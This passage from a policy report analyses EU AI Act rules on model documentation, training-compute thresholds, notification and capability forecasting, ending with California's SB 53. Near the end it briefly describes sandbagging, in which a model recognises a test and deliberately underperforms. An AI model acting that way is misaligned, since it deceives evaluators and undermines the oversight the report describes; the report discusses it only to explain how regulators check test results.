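No field requires the number of active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can have ten or more times as many total parameters as active ones, and using the total in the 6ND shortcut would overstate the training compute by the same factor. The active count can be estimated indirectly from the inference field, with the uncertainties just described.

The form also has no field for the number of tokens the model processed in training. It covers the size of the dataset, which is smaller than that number if the developer repeats data. For example, a model trained for four passes over 3 trillion tokens processes 12 trillion. If the developer repeated high-quality sources more often than the rest, as many do, even the average number of passes would not show how often each source was repeated.

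Providers report training compute as one total. Nearly all of it might go to learning to predict text, or a large share might go to later reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for successful attempts. The description of the training process may name both stages, but the provider doesn't have to divide the FLOP or the number of data points between them.

The form has no field for training loss, although the developer records it throughout training and could report it with almost no effort. A regulator could use the final loss to test a forecast made from parameters and data, though it would be less useful for comparing developers. The form also lacks fields for the smaller models that a developer trained to plan its large run.

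The AI Office could try to obtain the missing numbers. Signatories commit to supplying "any additional information" that the Office needs for its tasks, and Annex XI covers "other relevant details related to the training". As with the US proposal, an official has to think to ask for the numbers, but here the official must also justify the request.

### Access on request and confidentiality

Providers send the AI Office items from the completed form only on request, not automatically when they release a model. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the AI Office's tasks at that time. The AI Office also sets the deadline for the reply. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. They typically need the information to examine a high-risk system whose maker did not develop the underlying model.

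Signatories should make the smaller set of facts meant for downstream companies available to them without waiting for a request. If a company asks for further information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, or to meet its own duties under the Act, the signatory must answer within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The signatory may still protect its trade secrets.

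The provider doesn't need to have the documentation ready until it places the model on the market, which is too late for an early forecast. It must then keep the documentation up to date and retain earlier versions for ten years after release, which would let the AI Office study how a developer's models had changed.

Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect any trade secrets and confidential business information they receive, to secure the data against cyberattacks and to delete the data once they no longer need them for the original purpose (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Act's explanatory text gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities (European Commission, *Recital 167*).

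The deletion rule would make forecasting harder. The AI Office would need figures from many models over several years to fit a scaling law, and it could not keep every form it had requested for some other reason. It could request the old versions again, or argue that forecasting is part of its task of supervising the most capable models. It would then have to show that each figure was strictly necessary for the forecast.

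### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts providers of some open-source models from documenting the model for authorities and giving information to downstream companies. The licence must be free and open-source and allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a licence that restricts use does not qualify. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and how to use it.

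The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries such risk, so an open model above that threshold normally needs the full documentation.

For exempt models, a regulator can count the total parameters by downloading the weights and usually work out the active parameters from the architecture. Dataset size and training compute are harder to recover because neither is visible in the weights. Many developers of open models publish both figures voluntarily, but the exemption removes the duty to record them for the authorities. Providers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

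### The public summary of training content

The public summary is the only part of Article 53's documentation that providers must publish. The European Commission issued the template for it on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template is mandatory, unlike the Code of Practice. A provider must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, but has until 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025. A provider that fails to publish can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

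The template's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. It covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and requires the provider to list large public datasets, describe its web crawlers and name other AI models whose output it used as training data. It has no fields for parameters or compute. For the amount of data, the provider ticks one of three ranges for each type of content:

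| Type of content | Smallest range | Middle range | Largest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

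The sizes are measured after filtering and before training, so they don't include repeated passes over the data. Providers may leave out datasets that keep changing. The upper end of the middle range for text is 10,000 times the lower end, and under the refitted scaling law the data penalty at the lower end is about 29 times the penalty at the upper end.

To protect trade secrets, the European Commission chose "very broad ranges" and did not require the exact mix of sources. A recital of the Act supports this choice by calling for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The source of the data matters more to a copyright holder than the total, so the ranges are less of a problem for the template's own purpose than for forecasting.

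The size ranges in published summaries do little to distinguish models. OpenAI ticked the largest range for text, images, audio and video in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Mistral AI also ticked the largest text range, "more than 10 trillion" tokens, in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Ministral 3 3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 entries in July 2026 and found six in the largest text range, five in the middle one and none in the smallest. The six included Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face.

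Providers can voluntarily disclose more. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 17 trillion text tokens for Apertus 1.5, which comes in two versions whose names happen to include their parameter counts, 8 billion and 70 billion. If each version processed that text once, the 6ND shortcut gives about 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller and 7.1 × 10^24 for the larger. One summary covers both versions, so even an exact token count doesn't distinguish two models whose training compute may differ almost ninefold.

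Some answers are vaguer than the template allows. The template requires a list of the internet domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% of all domains the provider scraped (smaller companies can list fewer). OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra instead describes categories, such as academic repositories and government resources. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. The lab also found the summaries very hard to locate.

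More providers now publish summaries. According to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*, only four had done so by early 2026, all for small or open-source models. In its *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, the AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries and, in a preliminary analysis, identified 46 other models that should have one. The lab's highest grades mostly go to small and open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss institute. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

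## How the EU counts training compute for its threshold

Training compute, which providers report on the Model Documentation Form, also determines which of the AI Act's rules apply to a model. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates language, images or video is probably general-purpose, so its provider has the duties in Article 53. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Its provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

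### The two thresholds

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Act describes a general-purpose model only in broad terms, though one of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs) suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should qualify. The Commission therefore estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size, got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and chose 10^23. It had proposed a different value for public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of its original examples, research models from academic and non-profit groups, were unrepresentative.

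The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is above it but performs too narrow a set of tasks to be general-purpose. A model below it can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. A small model can also take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters is above 10^23 FLOP while one with 3.8 billion is below it, because the smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much text.

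The Act itself sets the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model with these capabilities carries systemic risk, and the Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In early 2025, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated that training a model at this threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

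The Commission chose compute mostly for practical reasons. It thought it impossible to list every capability that makes a model general-purpose, and it wanted a test simple enough for the many companies that have to work out whether the rules apply to them. Compute also combines model size and data size in one figure. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, and says it may change its approach and use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. The imperfection matters less because the threshold creates only a presumption, which either side can overturn.

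### What a provider counts

The guidelines define training compute differently for the two thresholds. For 10^23, a provider counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For 10^25, it counts cumulative training compute, which as a general rule covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. (A European Commission FAQ uses the word "cumulative" for both thresholds, but the annex to the guidelines separates them.)

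Cumulative compute includes parameter updates at every stage, from the main run to fine-tuning. It also includes the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless the data are publicly accessible. The provider must count the compute used to generate discarded data too. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

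Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. Erben and colleagues, who belonged to a pool of experts that advised the Commission, give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 to train on that move. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the total.

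The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer that collects text from the web may be unable to tell which pages a model wrote, let alone how much compute that took. Read literally, this exception also lets a developer leave out the compute it used to generate its own synthetic data if it publishes them. Erben and colleagues would have preferred to exclude all synthetic data, since a developer can reuse them for other models, but they acknowledged that a recital of the Act expressly includes synthetic data generation.

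A developer that combines the parameters of several models into one adds up the compute that went into all of them. Three models trained separately with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the upper threshold, but a model merged from them counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and is above it. This method prevents developers from avoiding the rules by training a large model in small pieces. The total also tends to overstate the merged model's ability because, as Erben and colleagues note, merging usually brings diminishing returns.

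The guidelines exclude several other uses of compute:

- **Parent models.** In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger parent model. The provider doesn't count the parent's own training.
- **Auxiliary models.** These include reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably work out how much of a model's ability comes from the compute spent on training its auxiliary models.
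- **Evaluations and red-team tests.** They measure the model without improving it. If they counted, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to test less.
- **Failed experiments and exploratory research.** They help only through the lessons people learn from them, and those lessons may benefit many later models.
- **Recomputation.** To save memory, training software often deletes intermediate results and calculates them again later. The repetition adds nothing to what the model learns.

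The exclusion of parent models matters most for a forecast. Suppose a parent with 200 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of private training text for a student with 10 billion parameters. Writing the text takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student on it takes 6 × 10^22, so the student's cumulative compute is 4.6 × 10^23. By the narrower count, which leaves out writing the text, it is below 10^23. If the provider also had to add the parent's training, which could be 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, even this small student would be above the upper threshold, and the threshold would no longer pick out the most advanced models. But the student may owe much of its ability to the parent, and a forecaster can't see that from the student's compute figure.

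### One total for several kinds of training

The table applies these rules to an invented model with 150 billion parameters, all of which it uses on every token.

| Use of compute | FLOP | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 8 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, most of which the developer discards | 1.6 × 10^24 | yes, all of it |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.2 × 10^24 | yes |
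| Training a reward model | 1 × 10^23 | no |
| Failed experiments | 2 × 10^24 | no |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | 1 × 10^23 | no |
| Training the older model that wrote the synthetic data | 3 × 10^25 | no |

The provider would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although the main run alone is below the threshold. Adding the stages together prevents a developer from getting under the threshold by moving compute from one stage to another. The 2024 US proposal had no rule for adding stages together.

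A forecaster would want the three counted items reported separately. Dividing the total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 6 × 150 billion gives 12.2 trillion training tokens, about 50% more than the true number. This error barely affects the predicted loss, which changes by less than 0.01 in the refitted scaling law from the first section. The division of compute between stages matters more for particular skills. A developer that spent nearly all of the total on the main run would report the same number as one that spent a fifth of it on reinforcement learning, but the second developer's model might be much better at mathematics or programming.

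The share of compute used after the main training run varies between models. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as its main run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, used about 20% of its compute after the main run, and its reasoning improved far more than that share would suggest.

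### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may choose their own method of estimation. The annex to the guidelines describes two, and one of them starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the maximum number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the average share of that maximum they achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

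The Commission applies this formula to an image generator with 1 billion parameters, which its developer trained for 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds, on Nvidia A100s. With a maximum of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, training took 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. Whether the model reaches the lower threshold depends on the assumed utilisation, since at 40% the total would be only 8.6 × 10^22. Erben and colleagues report typical utilisation of 20% to 60% for language models, so an outsider who has only the chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The developer can measure utilisation but must exclude recomputation. If its software repeats the whole forward pass, a figure based on the chips' total activity will be a third too high.

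The other method starts from the model's architecture. In general, the provider multiplies the number of passes made in training by the number of operations in each. For dense language models, the annex gives the shortcut from the first section, with P for parameters:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, running the dataset through the model 164 times. The number of training tokens, D, is therefore 61 billion × 164, or about 10 trillion, and the training compute, C, is about 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission gives 1.5 × 10^23). Using the dataset size from the documentation form as D would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 164 times too low.

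The guidelines limit the shortcut to "large" models, so that the extra computation for long texts is negligible. But they define a large model as one with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context, the text it processes at once. For a context of a million tokens, that is about 83,000 parameters, so every modern language model qualifies. This looks like a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the guidelines cite for the formula, compare the length of the context with the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside it. By their measure, training a model with a width of 16,000 on texts of 192,000 tokens would take about twice the computation that the shortcut gives. Developers usually do most of their training on much shorter texts, so the mistake will rarely matter, but a provider that relied on the Commission's definition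 could underestimate the compute for a long-context stage by half.

Both methods count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips typically work twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits, so a provider using the hardware method has to use the value of H for the number format it trained in. Equal counting works well for a threshold because, according to Erben and colleagues, models trained with the same number of operations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision perform almost equally.

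With the architecture method, a provider that has kept its token counts can calculate the compute for each stage separately. The hardware method includes everything that ran on the chips, and the provider can't divide the total afterwards without separate records. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). Reporting both would also have helped the AI Office spot mistakes, but the Commission requires only one.

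### A 30% margin and two significant figures

A provider's estimate of training compute must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because exact figures are hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. The provider must also record its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

A provider must give the compute to two significant figures, both when it notifies the Commission and in the compute field of the documentation form. The Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With the permitted error, the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second digit carries little information.

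For the upper threshold, the margin matters only for estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could in good faith send no notice even though training its model actually took 1.1 × 10^25. Since developers' training runs differ by factors of ten or more, few models will be in this range at any one time. The margin is also tolerable for forecasting loss, as the example in the first section showed.

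### Notifying the Commission

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate cumulative compute before the main training run starts, because they plan their use of chips well ahead. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period begins.

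Erben and colleagues think that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main run that its model will exceed the threshold. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, so the notice would arrive between a week before training starts and a week after. Large training runs usually take two to four months, so the Commission should learn of most such models well before they are finished.

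A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, even after release. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model, including later versions it sells under new names. If a provider used 8 × 10^24 FLOP before release and another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning afterwards, it would have to notify the Commission when it knew that the total would pass 10^25. This broad definition means the Commission doesn't have to decide which updates make a new model, but one compute total can cover several releases with quite different abilities.

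Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative cutoff for the compute used in the change is a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't know or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission says few modifications are currently this large. The rule spares thousands of small developers, but it also leaves out changes that use little compute and have big effects, such as the fine-tuning in the first section that sharply raised a small model's mathematics score.

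The guidelines list two items that a notice based on compute should contain:

1. the estimated compute, in FLOP and to two significant figures;
2. a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations.

These are enough to show that the model is above the threshold, which is what Article 52 requires of a notice. The description might reveal more, since a provider that explains its estimate with the 6PD formula may well state P and D. A provider that used the hardware formula, though, could describe its method fully without mentioning either. Erben and colleagues had recommended that notices also include the length of the training run, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and basic facts about the architecture. The AI Office could have used these to check the declared compute, and forecasters could have used the architecture as a starting point.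 Article 52 also doesn't require providers to submit a corrected figure when training ends.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the company, a power it has had since 2 August 2026. But it must first find out that the model exists and is above the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three advocacy groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, asked EU leaders for more capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but Article 52 doesn't require the list to include their compute.

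### No new threshold by December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems among other changes. It left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission appears not to have done so by early December 2026.

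The guidelines also seem to be unchanged. The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, dates the guidelines to 2026 but gives the same 10^23 threshold.

Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had made no commitment. Erben and colleagues had already recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that the AI Office could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

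Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a regulator that wanted to catch every model above a fixed level would have to keep lowering the threshold. The Act's definition instead supports raising the threshold, because it refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines state that this is not a fixed level of capability.

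## Capability results and forecasts that the EU rules request

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can try to show that it is less capable than expected for that amount of compute. To do so, the provider needs test results or a forecast of them. The Commission also considers such evidence when it designates a model on its own initiative, and providers of models with systemic risk must document their test results in any case.

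### Contesting a classification

When a provider notifies the European Commission that its model is above the threshold, it can attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the arguments must be well substantiated and "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The obvious argument is that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. To support it, the provider should include what it knows about the model's capabilities at the time of the notice, including "actual or forecasted benchmark results", for example from scaling analyses. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to add other information that bears on capability, such as:

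- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider curated and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output, the expected context length and the expected use of tools.

This is the closest the EU rules come to requesting a capability prediction. The list covers both inputs to the scaling law, and a scaling analysis normally includes results from the developer's smaller models, which the Model Documentation Form omits. Providers submit the arguments with the notice, when most of them would have no finished model to test and would have to forecast.

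The guidelines don't request an error range, though, and the outcome could depend on one. Suppose the leading models score 85% on a programming benchmark and a provider forecasts 60% for its own. The model is clearly behind the leaders on that benchmark if its true score could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, but it could match or beat them if the range is 40% to 90%. The provider also chooses the benchmarks, and it wants its model to look weak. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that many curves fit the same small training runs almost equally well, so a provider could present one that predicts a low score.

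The Commission has some protection against this, because a provider whose arguments it accepts must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or the information turns out to be incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A finished model that scored far above its forecast would presumably require a new notification. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the case would be harder to make at 6 × 10^25 FLOP than at 1.1 × 10^25.

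A provider can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing a systemic risk that still exists. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition for systemic risk, even while the provider contests the classification. They end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

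Only a provider that contests its status has to supply this evidence. Developers of the most capable models have little reason to contest theirs, since they would almost certainly lose, so any forecasts the Commission receives this way will tend to describe weaker models, probably not far above the threshold. It is unclear whether any provider has used the procedure so far, but more providers will have reason to use it as ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP.

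### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. It must consider seven criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Annex XIII* page. The table compares these criteria with the fields of the Model Documentation Form.

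| Criterion in Annex XIII | Does the form cover it? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | yes, the total |
| Quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens | size in a unit the provider chooses, quality only in words |
| Training compute in FLOP, or an indication from estimated cost, time or energy | yes, except cost |
| Kinds of input and output, and the state of the art for each | kinds only |
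| Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks without extra training, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | no |
| Reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users | no |
| Number of registered end-users | no |

The annex sets only one cut-off value, 10,000 business users, and gives the criteria no weights. It also has no formula for predicting capability from parameters, data and compute. Officials therefore have to weigh the seven criteria case by case. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page is more ambitious and calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated risk.

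This flexibility is useful when a model's training figures are misleading. The small student model in the previous section would look unremarkable on the first three criteria even if it had learned a great deal from its parent, but benchmark results could reveal that. In an FAQ on AI agents, the European Commission also says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation, and neither can be determined from a compute total.

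But the AI Office may not have benchmark results for a model below the threshold, because the form has no field for them and the Act requires evaluations to be documented only for models with systemic risk. The AI Office could demand information from the provider or run its own evaluation. The Commission has been able to enforce both powers since August 2026, according to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Anyone can download and test an open model. Since the AI Office can't test every model, a rough forecast from parameters, data and compute could help it choose which ones to test, though it would miss the distilled student.

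Under Article 52, a provider can request reassessment six months after a designation, and again six months after the Commission decides to keep it. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons". A provider could presumably cite newer models that have overtaken its own.

### Evaluation results on file

Section 2 of Annex XI adds to the documentation of models with systemic risk. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, it has three entries:

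1. a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations;
2. where applicable, a detailed description of adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, and of adaptations to the model, including fine-tuning;
3. where applicable, a detailed description of the system architecture, meaning how the software components fit together.

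These duties also apply to companies that haven't signed the Code. A provider may use public evaluation protocols or other methods. Section 2 doesn't require every provider to run a particular benchmark, and it has no entry for a forecast.

Providers give the results, like the rest of the technical documentation, to the AI Office only when it requests them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that in August 2026 the Office sent providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their special duties, which include evaluation.

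Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security Chapter must also keep "a detailed description of the model's architecture" for the AI Office. This description could be much more informative than the form's short architecture field and might well include the number of active parameters, but the chapter doesn't define "detailed".

### Forecasts of when a model will reach a risk tier

The European Commission's Safety and Security Chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a Framework that describes how the company manages such risks in general, and a Model Report for each model (or one for several closely linked models).

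In the Framework, the signatory must divide each risk into measurable tiers defined by capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For example, a tier for biological risk might begin where a model can give a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen. Four risks always need tiers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

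For every risk with tiers, the Code requires each signatory to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This is stricter about uncertainty than the guidelines are for a provider contesting its status. The forecast is for the company as a whole, so a signatory could answer "between March and September 2027" without saying which training run it expects to produce the model or how much compute that run will use.

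The AI Office could still connect a forecast to a particular model. If a company had forecast that it would reach its next cyberattack tier by summer, and then notified the Commission in January of a very large training run, the new model would be an obvious candidate for reaching that tier. The forecast can also arrive early enough to be useful. A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release, and then give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days. For a company's first model above the threshold, the AI Office would get access about five weeks after the notice, often while the main run is still under way.

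The chapter leaves the forecasting method open. A company could extrapolate from its smaller models, survey its researchers or use forecasts it has made jointly with other providers. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on timelines in an example framework for companies to adapt. A taskforce of signatories has discussed methods, including combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide one, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined estimate could help governments prepare, but it would hide the differences in methods and data that a regulator needs to know about to make a forecast for any one developer.

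### Compute as a trigger for testing

Signatories must also run what the chapter calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points for these evaluations and must describe and justify them in the Framework. The chapter's examples of what can define a trigger point include training compute, elapsed time, stages of development, user access and inference compute.

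A company could, for example, test a model after 5 × 10^24, 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would then be using compute to decide when to measure capability, and wouldn't have to use it as a proxy for capability. The scores would show how quickly the model was improving on each task, which is a better basis for a forecast than a single planned compute total. But the chapter doesn't set a fixed compute interval between tests, so another company could test at the end of each stage of development instead. Lighter-touch evaluations also don't have to meet the chapter's standards for rigorous testing, and the AI Office may have to request the results.

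### The Model Report

Signatories send the Model Report to the AI Office without waiting for a request, unlike the documentation form. It is due by the time they place the model on the market, although a company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The parts most relevant to capability are:

| Subject | What the report must contain |
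|---|---|
| Capabilities and training | a high-level description of the architecture, capabilities, training method and data, and how these differ from the company's other models |
| Evaluations | all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and how the company ran and scored the tests |
| Comparisons | how the scores compare with human performance where applicable, between versions of the model and between test settings |
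| Raw material | at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks |
| Next six months | a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model, and how future models may differ in capability |
| Wider changes | information on material changes in the risk landscape, for example scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capability |

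None of these entries requires a parameter count, a number of training tokens or a FLOP total. A high-level description of the data could be as general as the written answers on the documentation form. The scaling-law entry is only an example of relevant information, and it would fit a newly discovered relation better than a routine forecast of the next model's scores.

The report contains far more about measured capability than the other EU documents do. The random samples are particularly valuable, because an official can see whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer. They also partly address Chaudhry's concern about the US proposal, that average results can hide rare but dangerous successes. Five samples would usually miss those successes, but the company must also include any individual test run that materially affects the understanding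 of a risk.

For its most capable models, a signatory must normally update the report every six months. It must also update the report when something such as further training, new tools or more computation at inference undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Information on real-world use may improve these updates. At a July 2026 meeting, the AI Office discussed how such information could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

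### When a prediction is still useful

For a finished model, results from good tests largely make a prediction from training inputs unnecessary, because they include the effects of the data mixture, fine-tuning and tools, which the scaling law leaves out. Under the Code, a company can skip independent external evaluation for a risk if its new model is similarly safe to an older one that qualifies as a reference. To show this, the company must have run the benchmarks, rather than only forecast that the new model will score no higher.

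Before training ends, a prediction is often the only available estimate of a model's capabilities. Between the notice and the Model Report, the AI Office may have a compute total and a range of dates for reaching the next risk tier, but it would usually not have the planned numbers of parameters and training tokens.

A prediction can also help when officials doubt the test results. Poor prompting or missing tools can make a capable model look weak, which the Code calls under-elicitation. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. The Code requires signatories to minimise both risks and to bring out at least as much ability as the relevant misusers could, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it more computing time. If results from a company's earlier models suggested a score of 70% to 80% and the new model scored 45%, the AI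 Office would have a reason to ask for more samples or another test.

The discrepancy wouldn't prove the test was at fault, since task scores often depart from a smooth trend. The prediction would also be a weak check if the company had produced both numbers. Giving outsiders direct access would be a more convincing check. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's.

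Comparing companies is harder, and predicting results from training inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, found in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that companies' evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena adds that companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these were their decisions. To fit a predictive formula across several companies, the AI Office would need them to run at least some of the same tests in the same way.

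## California's transparency law and other US rules since 2025

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. It uses the 10^26 threshold from the rescinded federal order to decide which developers it covers, and requires them to publish information about risks and safety practices. Unlike the EU's rules, it doesn't require developers to report or record a model's training compute, parameter count or amount of data. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws.

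### Who SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the law's full text. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes computation for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages, as it might have under the 2024 federal proposal.

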